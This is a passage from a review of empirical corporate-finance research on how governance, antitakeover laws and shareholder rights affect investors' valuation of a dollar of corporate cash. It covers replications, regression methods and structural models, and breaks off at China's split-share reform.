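Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith report that good governance approximately doubles the value of cash. It nearly quadruples the value when governance is measured by takeover defences and raises it by 44% when measured by blockholders. A dollar of cash at a poorly governed firm is discounted by either 58 cents or 12 cents, depending on the measure. If investors applied these discounts to $100 million of cash, shareholders would lose either $58 million or $12 million of market value.

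The estimates are also imprecise. The working paper's significance levels imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.37 to $1.95 for the difference by takeover defences and $0.01 to $0.71 for the difference by blockholders. Both intervals exclude zero, which supports a relationship between governance and the value of cash, but they are so wide that they indicate little about the size of the effect.

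Waste can explain only part of the published differences in the value of a retained dollar. If ordinary issue costs limit that value to about $1.09, better management could raise it from $0.42 to $1.09 at most. Waste would then explain at most 67 cents of the $1.20 difference between firms grouped by takeover defences, and 21 cents of the 39-cent difference between firms grouped by blockholders. The rest must come from unusually high financing costs, chance or a fault in the method.

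Differences in financing needs could also explain some of the gap below $1.09. In Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample, firms with fewer takeover defences tend to be smaller, grow faster and lack a bond rating. Precautionary cash should be most valuable at such firms. The return equation allows the value of another dollar to vary with a firm's existing cash and debt, but not with its size, growth or bond rating, so some of the apparent effect of takeover defences could reflect the greater need for cash at small, growing firms. This is less of a concern for the effect of blockholders, whose stakes are only weakly related to growth and bond ratings, although those stakes also tend to be larger at smaller firms.

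An additional dollar of cash was worth about $1.29 on average in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's whole sample, but only $1.05 among firms with either large or small blockholders. Regression estimates do not average exactly, but for both figures to hold, the dollar would have to be worth around $1.75 at the firms left out of the second group, those with mid-sized blockholders. That is more than at either extreme. If blockholders raise the value of cash by monitoring managers, the dollar's value at these firms should fall between its values at the two extremes.

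Firms' actual use of cash provides another check on the estimates. The median firm with many takeover defences used up just over half of its excess cash in five years. Suppose investors expect managers to spend half of each retained dollar and eventually pay out the rest, and ignore tax and lost interest. A value of $0.88 would then mean that managers lose 24 cents of every dollar they spend, which is serious but believable. A value of $0.42 is impossible under these assumptions, because shareholders would receive 50 cents even if managers lost everything they spent.

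If managers eventually spent everything, a value of $0.42 would mean a loss of 58 cents per dollar. Losses that large can happen. Dasgupta, Li and Li note that among the eleven firms that won lawsuits, shareholders of the median winner gained only 30% of the award. But those firms, which Blanchard and colleagues studied, had very poor prospects, while Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's poorly governed group includes many ordinary large American companies. The blockholder estimate of $0.88 fits better with what is known about how such companies spend their money.

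### Controlling managers and weak shareholder rights

Governance differs more between countries than within the United States, so cross-country studies provide a stronger test. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2006) compared countries using the level method. *International Evidence on Cash Holdings and Expected Managerial Agency Problems* (Kalcheva and Lins, 2006) summarises their finding that a dollar of liquid assets was worth roughly a dollar to minority shareholders in countries that protect investors well, and much less in countries that protect them poorly.

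Unlike Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, Kalcheva and Lins examined the governance of individual firms. Their sample covered 5,102 nonfinancial firms in 31 countries in Western Europe, Asia and the emerging markets. To identify managers whom outside shareholders could not remove, they added up the voting rights of each firm's officers, directors, top managers and their families, including votes held indirectly through other companies. This group controlled 25% of the votes on average and was the largest blockholder in 54% of the firms.

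The blockholders here are managers with large stakes, who can use their votes to resist outside shareholders, whereas those in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's study are outside institutions that may monitor the managers.

Kalcheva and Lins related each firm's market value to its cash, its managers' control and the strength of shareholder rights in its country. They scored shareholder rights from 0 to 5 by how favourably company law treats outside shareholders. In countries with weak rights, another dollar of cash was worth $0.76 to outside shareholders at the average firm and $0.39 at firms whose managers were the largest blockholder. In countries with strong rights, the cash held by manager-controlled firms had no significant relationship with firm value.

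This suggests that good law can make up for managers' control of a firm. A controlling family in a country with strong shareholder rights may still prefer to keep cash, but a court can stop it from selling the firm's assets cheaply to relatives. Without that protection, outside shareholders depend mainly on the family's restraint.

The results on dividends are consistent with this. Where shareholder rights were weak, firms with controlling managers were worth more if they paid dividends. Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson also found that dividends were more closely related to firm value in countries with weaker investor protection. If a dollar is worth $0.39 inside the firm and shareholders pay no tax on dividends, paying it out makes them $0.61 better off. However, managers who treat outside shareholders fairly may also be the ones who pay dividends, so the higher value could partly reflect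 trust in the managers.

Kalcheva and Lins measured only whether managers could take advantage of shareholders. They did not have data on the managers' share of the profits, which determines how much of any waste the managers bear themselves. Managers with 60% of the votes lose 60 cents of each wasted dollar if they also own 60% of the shares, but if they own only 10%, they lose 10 cents and other shareholders lose 90.

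Companies with two classes of shares often give insiders' shares extra votes, so that insiders' voting rights exceed their share of the profits. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) used the return method to study such firms in the United States. They found that cash is worth less to outside shareholders when this gap is wider. The result concerns managers' incentives as well as their power, and differences between countries' laws can't explain it because all the firms operate under American law. But insiders choose whether to have two classes of shares, so these firms may differ from others in ways that also affect the value of their cash.

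The main weakness of Kalcheva and Lins's study is that it uses financial data from a single year, around the end of 1996, so they could not compare a firm with its own past, as Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith did. A controlling family might save cash because its business is declining, and investors would put a low value on the firm even if the family planned to return every dollar. The regressions control for cash flow and capital spending, but these may not capture everything investors know about a firm's future.

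### Why expected waste is a plausible explanation

A retained dollar is worth less in countries with weak shareholder rights, according to cross-country estimates. Financing costs can't easily explain this, because outside finance is usually harder to obtain in those countries, which should make retained cash worth more. Kalcheva and Lins controlled for the development of each country's credit market and found no sign that cash was relatively more valuable where shareholder protection was poor. If financing costs do raise the value of cash there, the loss investors expect from bad management must be larger than the measured discount.

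Payout taxes could lower the value of cash throughout a country, but they do not easily explain why a dollar of cash is worth $0.39 rather than $0.76 when managers are the largest blockholder. Shareholders with the same tax status usually pay the same rate whoever controls the firm. Controlling managers might postpone payouts, but the delay would not increase the tax. Debt is a more plausible explanation. Kalcheva and Lins controlled for its effect on firm value, but that control does not account for the possibility that cash is worth less at indebted firms.

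The American evidence adds two patterns that fit the idea that investors expect firms to waste cash. Governance made no measurable difference to the value of cash at firms that were short of it, but a large difference at firms with an excess. A general preference among investors for well-governed firms would not produce this contrast, because it would raise the value of the whole firm however much cash it held. The firms whose cash investors valued least also spent it fastest and earned less on their assets afterwards. Investors who had watched such firms would have good reason to pay less than a dollar for the next dollar those firms kept.

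The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Studies using several measures of governance, two kinds of regression and data from dozens of countries suggest that investors value cash less when managers are harder to control. But the studies share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods were independent. They all infer the value of cash from ordinary variation in how much firms hold, and managers choose those amounts with the firm's prospects in mind. Halford and colleagues, as well as Dasgupta, Li and Li, dispute whether the return method measures the marginal value of cash at all.

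## How the price estimates fare in replications and structural models

Halford and colleagues tried to reproduce Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's comparison of well and poorly governed American firms, using the same return equation, years and two measures of governance. They also found that cash was worth more at well-governed firms, but the difference was much smaller.

### Replicating the governance gap

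The table compares the published values from 2007 with the new ones. "Extremes limited" and "extremes kept" refer to two ways of handling outliers.

| Measure and version | Poorly governed | Well governed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences, original | $0.42 | $1.62 | $1.20 |
| Replication, extremes limited | $0.88 | $1.23 | $0.35 |
| Replication, extremes limited, 1990–2006 | $0.93 | $1.27 | $0.34 |
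| Replication, extremes kept | $0.86 | $1.63 | $0.77 |
| Blockholders, original | $0.88 | $1.27 | $0.39 |
| Replication, extremes limited | $1.22 | $1.37 | $0.15 |
| Replication, extremes limited, 1980–2011 | $1.11 | $1.12 | $0.02 |
| Replication, extremes kept | $1.54 | $1.49 | −$0.05 |

The standard error of the 35-cent difference implies a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 57 cents, so governance as measured by takeover defences still matters in the replication, though it explains far less than in the original study. The difference between firms with large and small blockholders could be due to chance even in the original years, and it nearly disappears in the longer sample. These results weaken the evidence for the blockholder estimate, which had seemed the more believable of the two.

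Outliers seem to explain part of the discrepancy. Regression minimises squared errors, so a few extreme firms can change the result a great deal. Researchers in this field usually winsorise their data, which means replacing the most extreme values with less extreme ones. If 99% of share returns are below 200%, for example, a return of 900% counts as 200%. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith report that they winsorised the top and bottom 1% of each variable. But Halford and colleagues could get close to the original value for firms with few takeover defences only when they left the extreme values in.

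Outliers can't fully explain the differences from the original study. Keeping them in the sample gives an estimate of $0.86 for firms with many takeover defences, about twice the original $0.42, and moves the blockholder results further from the published ones. Halford and colleagues also had more observations than the original study, for reasons they could not identify.

It is not obvious which treatment is right. Halford and colleagues lean towards keeping the extremes, because a ninefold gain is real money to shareholders and researchers who study share returns do not usually remove such gains. But the estimate then depends on very few firms. In the takeover-defence sample of 12,717 observations, winsorising changes only about 250 values of each variable but reduces the difference from 77 cents to 35.

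Halford and colleagues also tested whether governance matters at the firms where theory predicts it should. They guessed each firm's financial situation from how easily its earnings cover its interest payments and how highly investors value its industry relative to book value. A firm with low interest cover in a highly valued industry probably needs outside money, while a firm with high interest cover in an industry with a low valuation probably has cash to pay out.

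When extreme values were kept, takeover defences made a significant difference to the value of a dollar of cash only at firms likely to be raising money, where theory predicts no difference. A dollar was worth $2.60 at the well-governed firms in this group and $1.28 at the others. When extreme values were limited, the only significant difference was at firms likely to have spare cash, as theory predicts. But a dollar was worth $1.70 at the well-governed firms there, far too much for cash that the firm should pay out. These groups contain only 345 and 493 observations, so the lack of significant differences elsewhere is weak evidence that governance doesn't matter.

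### A dollar gained and a dollar lost

If a firm's next dollar of cash is worth 90 cents, the firm's market value should rise by 90 cents when it gains a dollar and fall by 90 cents when it loses one. Halford and colleagues used this to test the return method on 129,530 annual observations of American firms from 1972 to 2017. They estimated the marginal value of cash at $1.07 in years when a firm's cash rose and $0.15 in years when it fell. Limiting extreme values changed the estimates to $1.02 and $0.43.

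Firms that gain cash may differ from firms that lose it. A growing company might value cash highly and save it, while a company with nothing to invest in pays it out. To rule this out, Halford and colleagues picked firms whose cash rose one year and fell the next. With extreme values kept in the data, the estimated value of a dollar dropped from $1.20 to $0.14 within a year. At firms whose cash first fell and then rose, it rose from $0.16 to $1.17.

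The value of cash at a single firm could change from one year to the next, but a drop from $1.20 to $0.14 per dollar would also show up in stock returns. If the firm held $100 million, its shareholders would lose $106 million even if it spent nothing. Firms that start the second year with a lot of cash should therefore have unusually low returns. In the data, their returns were no lower than those of other firms, and often higher.

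Part of the asymmetry probably comes from changes in cash that investors had expected and already priced in. When Halford and colleagues used only the part of each change in cash that a firm's other characteristics did not predict, the values were $0.85 for gains and $0.61 for losses. The 24-cent gap is still statistically significant but much smaller than before. This suggests that the method works worst with raw changes in cash, which Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith used in their main tests.

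A second test covered firms whose cash changed by less than 1% of their market value. Investors should learn little about a firm's future from such small changes, so the estimates should be more accurate. Instead, they rose to $3.15 with extreme values kept and $3.33 with them limited.

Suppose a firm's cash rises by $5 million in a year that also brings good news worth $11 million, and the equation's other terms don't capture the news. Market value rises by $16 million, so each dollar of cash appears to be worth $3.20 instead of $1. If cash had risen by $100 million alongside the same news, each dollar would have appeared to be worth $1.11. Restricting the sample to small changes in cash can therefore inflate the estimate, because the news that accompanies a small change need not be small.

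### Attempts to repair the method

The return equation combines all of a firm's dealings with investors into one term, net financing. Halford and colleagues replaced it with four, because investors draw different conclusions from a share issue than from a bond issue that raises the same cash. The value of a dollar was then $0.92 when cash rose and $0.18 when it fell, a slight improvement. They also dropped every year in which a firm completed an acquisition or was acquired and, in a separate test, firms that issued or bought back many shares. The two values moved closer together but still differed significantly.

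Estimating the value separately for firms in different financial situations did not solve the problem either. With extreme values limited, the estimates for firms likely to have spare cash were $1.08 for gains and $0.38 for losses. The two estimates were close only at firms where much of an extra dollar would go to lenders, at $0.49 and $0.42. Some later studies, including Nihat Aktas, Christodoulos Louca and Dimitris Petmezas (2019) on overconfident chief executives, have nevertheless separated firms this way, which at least shows whether a difference appears at firms where theory predicts one.

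The method does better when researchers compare firms by their access to finance. Halford and colleagues sorted firms in four ways: by size, age, payouts and whether they had a debt rating. With extreme values limited, a retained dollar was worth between $1.01 and $1.12 at firms likely to find outside money expensive and between $0.61 and $0.89 at the others. Nearly all of these estimates are plausible, their order matches theory, and the pattern largely holds when the extreme values are left unchanged. A biased method can therefore still rank some groups of firms correctly.

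The results on managers' incentives are less stable. Yixin Liu and David Mauer found in 2011 that cash was worth less when a chief executive's pay rose more with share-price volatility. In the replication, the result was significant only when extreme values were limited and firms were sorted into groups instead of ranked on a continuous scale. Every estimate of the value of a dollar of cash in that sample was above $1.20, as if all the firms were short of cash.

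Masulis, Wang and Xie's finding on companies with two classes of shares also depends on the treatment of outliers. Halford and colleagues confirmed that cash was worth less the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits, but the result was no longer statistically significant when they limited the extremes of every variable. Where it was significant, the estimated value of a dollar of cash at firms with little conflict between insiders and other shareholders was about $1.70, more than ordinary financing costs can explain.

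The level method, which relates market value to the amount of cash instead of its change, also gives unreliable estimates. Halford and colleagues ran six versions of it and considered only one reasonable. That version valued a dollar of excess cash at $0.37 when cash was rising and $0.25 when it was falling, but neither value was distinguishable from zero. When they limited extreme values, the estimates for excess cash were negative, which would mean that an extra dollar of excess cash makes a firm less valuable.

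This matters for the evidence from other countries, most of which comes from the level method. The test used only American firms, so it can't show how large the errors are in comparisons between countries, but it casts doubt on reading values such as $0.39 and $0.76 as dollar amounts.

### Why a change in cash carries news about profits

Halford and colleagues concluded that changes in cash carry information about a firm that the other terms in the equation miss. Dasgupta, Li and Li trace the problem to an accounting identity:

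cash flow + net financing = investment + increase in cash + dividends

Once a regression holds investment, dividends and financing fixed, one firm's cash can rise more than another's only if its cash flow is higher. For example, if two firms each invest $60 million, pay $20 million in dividends and raise no money, cash must rise by $20 million at the firm with a cash flow of $100 million and by $30 million at the firm with a cash flow of $110 million. Investors may value the second firm at much more than $10 million above the first, because a firm that earned more this year will probably earn more next year.

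The algebra is short. Let ΔC be the increase in cash, I investment, D dividends minus any money raised, and E cash flow. A regression that explains a firm's return by

γ₁ΔC + γ₂I + γ₃D

can be rewritten by replacing ΔC with E − I − D, which gives

γ₁E + (γ₂ − γ₁)I + (γ₃ − γ₁)D

The coefficient on cash flow is the same γ₁ that researchers had interpreted as the value of cash. Adding cash flow as a control doesn't help, because the four quantities are then collinear and their effects can't be separated in the regression.

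Faulkender and Wang's equation uses slightly different terms, so the identity holds only approximately. Dasgupta, Li and Li used 116,946 annual observations of American firms to test how much this matters. After they redefined investment and financing to match the identity, the coefficient on the change in cash was 0.967. When they replaced the change in cash with cash flow, the coefficient on cash flow was 0.955.

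Their second objection concerns the other side of the equation. The return on a share includes its dividend. If a firm keeps a dollar it could have paid out, its share price rises but its dividend falls by a dollar, so the total return would not change even if the market valued the retained cash at a full dollar. Only the rise in the share price measures what the retained dollar is worth. The equation's dividend term reduces this problem but does not remove it.

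To measure how large the method's errors can be, Dasgupta, Li and Li applied it to simulated firms whose true marginal value of cash they knew. Each of 100 simulations contained 5,000 firms over 30 years. The firms differed only in the random shocks to their productivity. In one version, about two-thirds of a shock carried over to the next year, matching the researchers' estimate for real firms. In another, 30% carried over, and in the last, none did.

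| Share of a productivity shock that carries over | Value according to the return method | True average value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 67.6% | $3.09 | $0.96 |
| 30% | $1.30 | $0.97 |
| 0% | $0.94 | $0.96 |

The true value hardly changes, while the estimate more than triples. The size of the error makes sense because the return method also captures expected future profits. If a firm earns an unexpected dollar this year and each later year's gain is 67.6% of the previous year's, investors can expect another 68 cents next year, 46 cents the year after, and so on, for a total of about $3.09 before discounting. This total is closer to the estimate than it should be, because the model applies the percentage to productivity and not directly to profit.

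But the simulation exaggerates the error in published estimates. Real firms' cash also changes for reasons that have little to do with future profits, such as a customer paying in January instead of December. Faulkender and Wang's equation includes the change in earnings, which accounts for some of the news about future profits. In the real data, an extra dollar of earnings that also arrives as cash is associated with about $1.53 of market value, and the regression attributes 58 cents of that to the earnings. The remaining 96 cents may still reflect some news about future profits, but far less than the two extra dollars in the simulation.

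Dasgupta, Li and Li found consistent evidence in a direct test on real firms. They estimated how long each firm's productivity shocks lasted and split the firms at the median. The return method's estimate of a dollar's value was about 10 cents higher at the firms with longer-lasting shocks. They had only ten years of data per firm, so their estimates of persistence were imprecise, which usually makes an effect look smaller than it is.

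These results offer another possible reason why gains and losses of cash seem to have different values. If good years tend to last longer than bad ones, investors will react more to a dollar gained than to a dollar lost, even if the cash itself is worth the same. The same problem affects governance comparisons, since a firm with few takeover defences might have longer-lasting profits, which would make its cash look more valuable. Judging by the 10-cent difference, this could explain a fair part of a 35-cent governance gap but very little of a $1.20 gap.

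### Estimating the value from a model of managers

Bolton and colleagues note that theory directly gives the marginal value of cash only for firms with no financial constraint and firms about to raise money. For all other firms, researchers need a model of how the firm will act.

Researchers choose the parameters of a structural model so that its simulated firms resemble real ones. Boris Nikolov and Toni Whited built such a model in *Agency Conflicts and Cash* (2014), and Dasgupta, Li and Li adapted it to value a dollar of cash. Each year the manager observes the firm's productivity, then decides how much to invest and how much cash to keep. If the firm's own money falls short, it raises more, paying a fixed cost plus a percentage of the amount raised. The manager owns some of the shares, receives a fraction of profit as a bonus, and diverts a small fraction of both profit and cash for private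 use. The bonus and the diverted profit give the manager a reason to build a larger firm than the owners want, and the diverted cash gives the manager a reason to hoard cash.

Researchers fit the model by guessing its parameters, working out the manager's best decisions and simulating thousands of firms that follow them. They compare the simulated firms with real ones, then change the parameters and repeat until the two match as closely as possible. Dasgupta, Li and Li matched twelve averages and variances from 2,028 American firms between 1993 and 2017. On average, real firms held 16.6% of their assets in cash, and simulated firms held 18.0%. The averages for investment and profit were even closer. However, investment varied five times as much among real firms as among simulated ones, and outside financing eight times as much, so the model describes a typical firm much better than an unusual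 one.

Different figures help to estimate different parameters. For example, higher fixed operating costs make simulated firms hold more cash, and more diversion lowers their market value relative to book value. Dasgupta, Li and Li set eight other parameters separately, including the manager's 5.1% stake.

In Nikolov and Whited's estimates, outside finance costs between 4.3% and 6.5% of the amount raised, and they consider the lower figure more reasonable. Dasgupta, Li and Li put the percentage cost at 2.6% and describe their estimates of managers' bonuses and diversion as similar to Nikolov and Whited's. Their draft of January 2022 gives these averages for one more dollar of cash:

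| Step | Average value |
|---|---|
| Before losses to managers' private aims | $1.018 |
| Loss because managers gain from larger bonuses | −$0.0085 |
| Loss because managers divert money | −$0.0048 |
| Value to shareholders | $1.005 |

If these figures are right, managers' private aims cost shareholders about 1.3 cents per retained dollar, or $1.3 million on $100 million of cash. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's two estimates for poorly governed firms imply discounts of $58 million and $12 million on the same amount.

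The $1.018 average mainly reflects the share of firms that raised outside money during the year, which must have been about 70%. The model sets the value at $1.026 for any firm that did and at $1 for almost any other. Only 48 of the 14,283 observations fell outside these two cases. With Nikolov and Whited's 4.3% financing cost, the average would be about $1.03.

The treatment of firms that raise money is also questionable. In the model, no firm would raise money and pay some out in the same year, because it could avoid the cost of raising money by doing less of both. Real firms often do both, and Dasgupta, Li and Li cite a study by Joan Farre-Mensa, Roni Michaely and Martin Schmalz that puts the share at 42%. They still value an extra dollar at such a firm at $1.026, though it would be worth no more than $1 if the firm simply added it to the payout.

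Payout tax makes a larger difference than either of these problems. The main model leaves it out, on the assumption that the tax roughly cancels any benefit a firm gets from reassuring investors with a payout. Dasgupta, Li and Li calculate that a 20% tax on payouts would reduce the average value by about 15%, because 77% of their observations include a dividend or buyback. That would lower the $1.005 estimate to about $0.85. Faulkender and Wang's average of $0.94 lies between these two figures, so the estimates from the model and the return method differ much less for average firms than for poorly governed ones.

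### How managers can waste money in the model

The small agency loss depends on what the model allows managers to do. According to the estimates, a manager diverts 0.0078% of the firm's cash each year, or $7,800 from $100 million. Shareholders lose more than this because the manager bears only 5.1% of the loss. A manager who gains 0.07 cents in private benefits from keeping a dollar will accept a loss to the firm's owners of up to about 1.3 cents, since the manager's share of that loss is also 0.07 cents.

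In the fitted model, the cash hoarding that Jensen's followers worry about can't arise from diversion alone. Keeping an extra $1 million lets the manager divert $78 a year, but the firm pays 20% tax on the 1.2% interest it earns, or $2,400, and the manager's share of that tax is about $122. Most of the agency loss comes instead from firms that would invest an extra dollar, because more investment means larger future profits and bonuses.

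Acquisitions, the main way managers waste cash in studies of spending, play almost no part in this result. Dasgupta, Li and Li measure investment as capital spending minus sales of property, so a $500 million acquisition does not appear in the investment data the model has to match. The model also assumes that a manager takes small amounts of the firm's cash steadily. A real manager may leave the money alone for nine years and spend most of it on a bad acquisition in the tenth. Investors would discount the cash for that risk from the start, but the fitted model would miss the risk unless the discount also lowered the average market-to-book ratio.

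That ratio is an imprecise guide to diversion because it also depends on growth, market power and the many valuable assets that accountants leave off the balance sheet, such as brands and most research. The model will underestimate diversion if these factors raise the ratio for real firms and it doesn't allow for them, and overestimate it if real firms have problems that the model leaves out.

Nikolov and Schmid (2013), in *Testing Dynamic Agency Theory via Structural Estimation*, reached a different conclusion with another kind of model. They assume that investors and managers agree on the best possible contract and carry it out through the firm's cash, debt and shares. Their model can explain how large American companies finance themselves and invest only if the conflict between managers and investors is "substantial". This is consistent with a marginal value of cash close to one dollar,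 because a good contract can prevent most of the waste that a serious conflict would otherwise cause. But the difference in conclusions shows that structural estimates of agency problems depend heavily on the model.

### What one set of parameters hides

Dasgupta, Li and Li use the same financing cost, bonus rate and rate of diversion for every firm in the main sample. Suppose nine firms in ten waste nothing and the tenth wastes 20 cents of every retained dollar. The average loss is 2 cents, and the estimate from a model with one set of parameters would be around 2 cents for an ordinary firm in either group. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith studied how the tenth firm differs from the rest, which is impossible with a model that assumes managers are the same at every firm.

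In the fitted model, differences between firms come only from their size, cash, productivity and recent financing. When Dasgupta, Li and Li sorted firms by size, the value to shareholders was lowest in the middle third, at $0.988, and highest among the largest firms, at $1.015. No group was close to the $0.42 or even the $0.88 that Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith reported for poorly governed firms. The model applies a single rate of diversion to every firm, so it could hardly have produced values that low.

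The 2022 draft also reported that cash was worth more at firms that held more of it. A dollar was worth $1.010 in the third of firms with the highest cash ratios and $1.001 in the third with the lowest. Just over half of the difference arose because cash-rich firms raised outside money more often, and the rest because their managers gained less from another dollar. Dasgupta, Li and Li concluded that activist investors who target cash-rich firms could be destroying value.

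Dasgupta, Li and Li's final version, published in *Management Science* in 2025, reverses this finding. According to its abstract, firms with large amounts of cash and capital have a lower marginal value of cash. The abstract also describes a hump-shaped relationship between debt and the marginal value of cash. The draft's model did not distinguish debt from other outside finance, so the published estimates probably come from a revised model. The new result agrees with the precautionary theory and with Faulkender and Wang's regressions, and it removes the draft's main argument against the activists.

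The reversal is a reason to rely less on the draft's other figures. The difference between cash-rich and cash-poor firms was less than one cent, about the same size as the agency losses. If a revision could change the sign of that difference, it could also change the estimated agency losses by a large proportion. The average might still stay close to one dollar, since it depends mainly on the cost of outside finance. Bolton, Chen and Wang's simulated average of $1.006, from a model without agency costs, supports this for firms whose managers act in their owners' interests.

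Separate estimates for firms with different kinds of managers would better test the governance gap. Dasgupta, Li and Li come closer to this by fitting the bonus and diversion parameters separately for firms before and after large tariff cuts, which exposed their managers to more foreign competition.

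## What changes in law, tax and listing rules show

Firms partly choose their own governance, so it is hard to tell whether good governance makes cash more valuable or just accompanies something else that does. Attig, El Ghoul and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Large Shareholders and the Value of Cash Holdings*, studied 2,723 firms in Western Europe and East Asia that had a controlling shareholder. Investors valued excess cash more highly if at least one other shareholder had over 10% of the votes. Another large shareholder may stop the controlling owner from taking the money. But investors may also prefer to buy large stakes in firms with good prospects, which have more use for cash. All the data came from 1999, so Attig and colleagues could not check whether cash became more valuable after a second large shareholder arrived, and they warn that omitted variables may have influenced the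 result.

A change in the law can help show what causes what because most firms have no say in when it happens. Suppose a state makes takeovers harder, and the firms it protects raise their cash from 10% to 13% of assets. If similar firms elsewhere go from 10% to 11% over the same years, the estimated effect of the law is 2 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between the two groups and anything that affects both equally, such as lower interest rates. It fails if the two groups' cash holdings would have changed by different amounts without the law, for example because the state passed it to help firms that were already in trouble.

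### Antitakeover laws and the amount of cash

Between 1985 and 1997, 33 American states passed business combination laws. These laws block mergers and asset sales between a company and a bidder for two to five years after the bidder's stake exceeds a certain size. A raider who borrowed to buy the shares therefore can't use the company's assets to repay the debt during that time.

A company is covered by the antitakeover law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where it operates. Suppose two chip makers have their headquarters in California, but one is incorporated there and the other in Delaware. Only the Delaware company gained protection in February 1988, because California passed no such law. Researchers can therefore compare firms that share an industry and a local economy but differ in their protection from takeover.

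Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, made this comparison and found that cash holdings rose by an average of 13% after a law passed. The firms' share prices became about 5% less volatile, and the firms made 27% more acquisitions. Two-thirds of the additional acquisitions took firms into new industries. When a firm announced an acquisition after a law passed, its share price fell by an average of 1.2%.

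These acquisitions resemble the waste that Jensen described, but his explanation predicts waste at firms with large cash flows and little debt. The additional acquisitions came from firms with small cash flows and a lot of debt, whose managers also tended to own more of the shares. Gormley and Matsa conclude that the managers were trying to protect themselves against the firm's failure, in which they would have lost both their jobs and their savings.

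This finding complicates Jensen's case for debt. Debt makes failure more likely, so it gives managers who are safe from takeover more reason to avoid risk. Large managerial shareholdings have a similar effect. However, firms with little debt or managerial ownership tended to become less profitable after the laws, which suggests that their managers made less effort. Remedies for low effort can therefore worsen risk avoidance, and vice versa.

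The size of the increase in cash is uncertain. Fich, Harford and Yore (2024), in *The Effect of Takeover Protection in Quiet Life and Bonding Firms*, studied 9,755 American firms between 1972 and 2010 and found an increase of 4.4%. Their significance level implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 8%, well below the earlier estimate of 13%. Both estimates are small compared with the differences between countries.

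Yun (2009), in *The Choice of Corporate Liquidity and Corporate Governance*, found that firms increased their cash relative to their credit lines when the threat of takeover weakened. A bank can usually refuse to lend under a credit line if the firm breaks the loan's conditions, but managers can spend cash without asking. The shift was smaller at firms with good internal governance, which suggests that managers valued this freedom more than their shareholders did.

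Other American comparisons point the opposite way. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell found that weakly governed firms held less cash. *Three essays in corporate finance*, a University of Alabama dissertation, reports that firms in states without business combination laws held more cash than firms in states with them, even after adjusting for firms' choice of state. It attributes this to firms using cash to defend themselves when the law does not protect them. If so, firms should have reduced their cash when a new law passed. The studies that followed firms through the change found an increase, and they are better evidence of the laws' effect because they compare each firm with its own past.

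### What the laws did to the value of a dollar

Fich and colleagues found that the value of a retained dollar rose with business combination laws, whereas it should have fallen if investors had expected the laws to lead to more waste. Using the return method, they estimate that an additional dollar was worth about 62 cents at the average firm without such a law and about 24 cents more with one. They also found a rise of 21 cents after states passed laws endorsing poison pills, a defence that lets a company's other shareholders buy new shares cheaply when an unwelcome bidder acquires a large stake.

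Fich and colleagues argue that protection from takeover makes a firm a more reliable partner. A carmaker may hesitate to design a model around one supplier's part if a raider could buy the supplier and abandon the two companies' informal understanding. If the law makes a takeover unlikely, the carmaker can commit to the part, and the supplier has more good uses for its cash. To test this, Fich and colleagues identified firms in competitive industries that made more than two-thirds of their sales to one customer. They also identified firms in concentrated industries with few competing imports, where managers can most easily neglect their work.

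| Firms | Change in the value of a dollar after a business combination law |
|---|---|
| All firms | +$0.24 to +$0.27 |
| Firms with a dominant customer | +$0.63 to +$0.80 |
| Firms with little competition | −$0.26 to −$0.30 |
| Firms in neither group | +$0.26 |

At firms with little competition, the market value of a retained dollar fell from about $0.59 to $0.29 in one version of the regression and from $0.76 to $0.50 in another. This agrees with Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's view that investors discount cash when managers are hard to control.

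The average increase is harder to explain. Firms with a dominant customer make up only about 3% of the sample, so they can account for no more than two cents of the increase. Almost all of it comes from firms in neither group. Managers there may have been able to plan further ahead because they no longer feared a takeover after one bad year. But the value of a dollar rose at firms raising cash and not at firms distributing it, although in theory governance matters most at firms with cash to spare. A greater need for cash explains this pattern better than a change in how much cash firms waste.

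The increase in the value of cash after the laws could also reflect a general rise over time. Business combination laws protected none of the firms in the sample in 1985 but 89% by 1995. Bates, Chang and Chi found that the estimated value of cash rose over these decades for other reasons. The main equation uses one basic value for a dollar before the laws and another after them, so its estimate of their effect would include much of any general rise. When Fich and colleagues dropped the years before 1983, the increase shrank to 18 or 19 cents. The fall at firms with little competition is more informative because a general rise cannot explain it.

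There are also doubts about using the laws as an experiment. Earlier state laws had deterred takeovers until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1982, and later court rulings affected how much protection the new ones gave. Fich and colleagues controlled for the main rulings, other takeover laws and firms that had lobbied for protection, and the value of a dollar still rose. Many researchers have also tested the same laws for effects on a range of outcomes. At the usual standard of significance, when there is no effect, about one test in twenty will still find one. The main result also passes the stricter standard that other researchers have proposed to correct for this.

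These results make Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's governance gap look less secure. A law protects good and bad managers alike, but their index mostly counts defences that firms adopted themselves, and managers who already intended to waste money may have had more reason to adopt them. The defences may therefore have been more a sign of which firms investors distrusted than a cause of the waste.

### Tariff cuts and China's share reform

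If managers waste more when they face little competition, more competition should reduce the waste. Dasgupta, Li and Li's separate estimates for firms before and after large tariff cuts are consistent with this. After the cuts, managers diverted significantly less, and a dollar of cash became more valuable to shareholders.

The lower estimate of diversion is better evidence of improved governance than the higher value of cash. Foreign competition reduces profits, so firms need more outside money, which makes each dollar they already have more valuable even if governance doesn't improve. Dasgupta, Li and Li give this as one of their two explanations for the increase. But if competition also changes firms' costs or market power and the model holds these fixed, the diversion estimate may attribute some of the effect to managers.

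China's split-share reform gave controlling owners a stronger interest in the share price. Until 2005, about two-thirds of the shares in listed companies could not be traded on the stock market. Most of these belonged to the state or other controlling owners, who gained little from a higher share price because they could not sell. The reform made these shares tradable, and their owners compensated the other shareholders for the change. Firms converted at different times, so researchers can compare those that had converted with those that had not.

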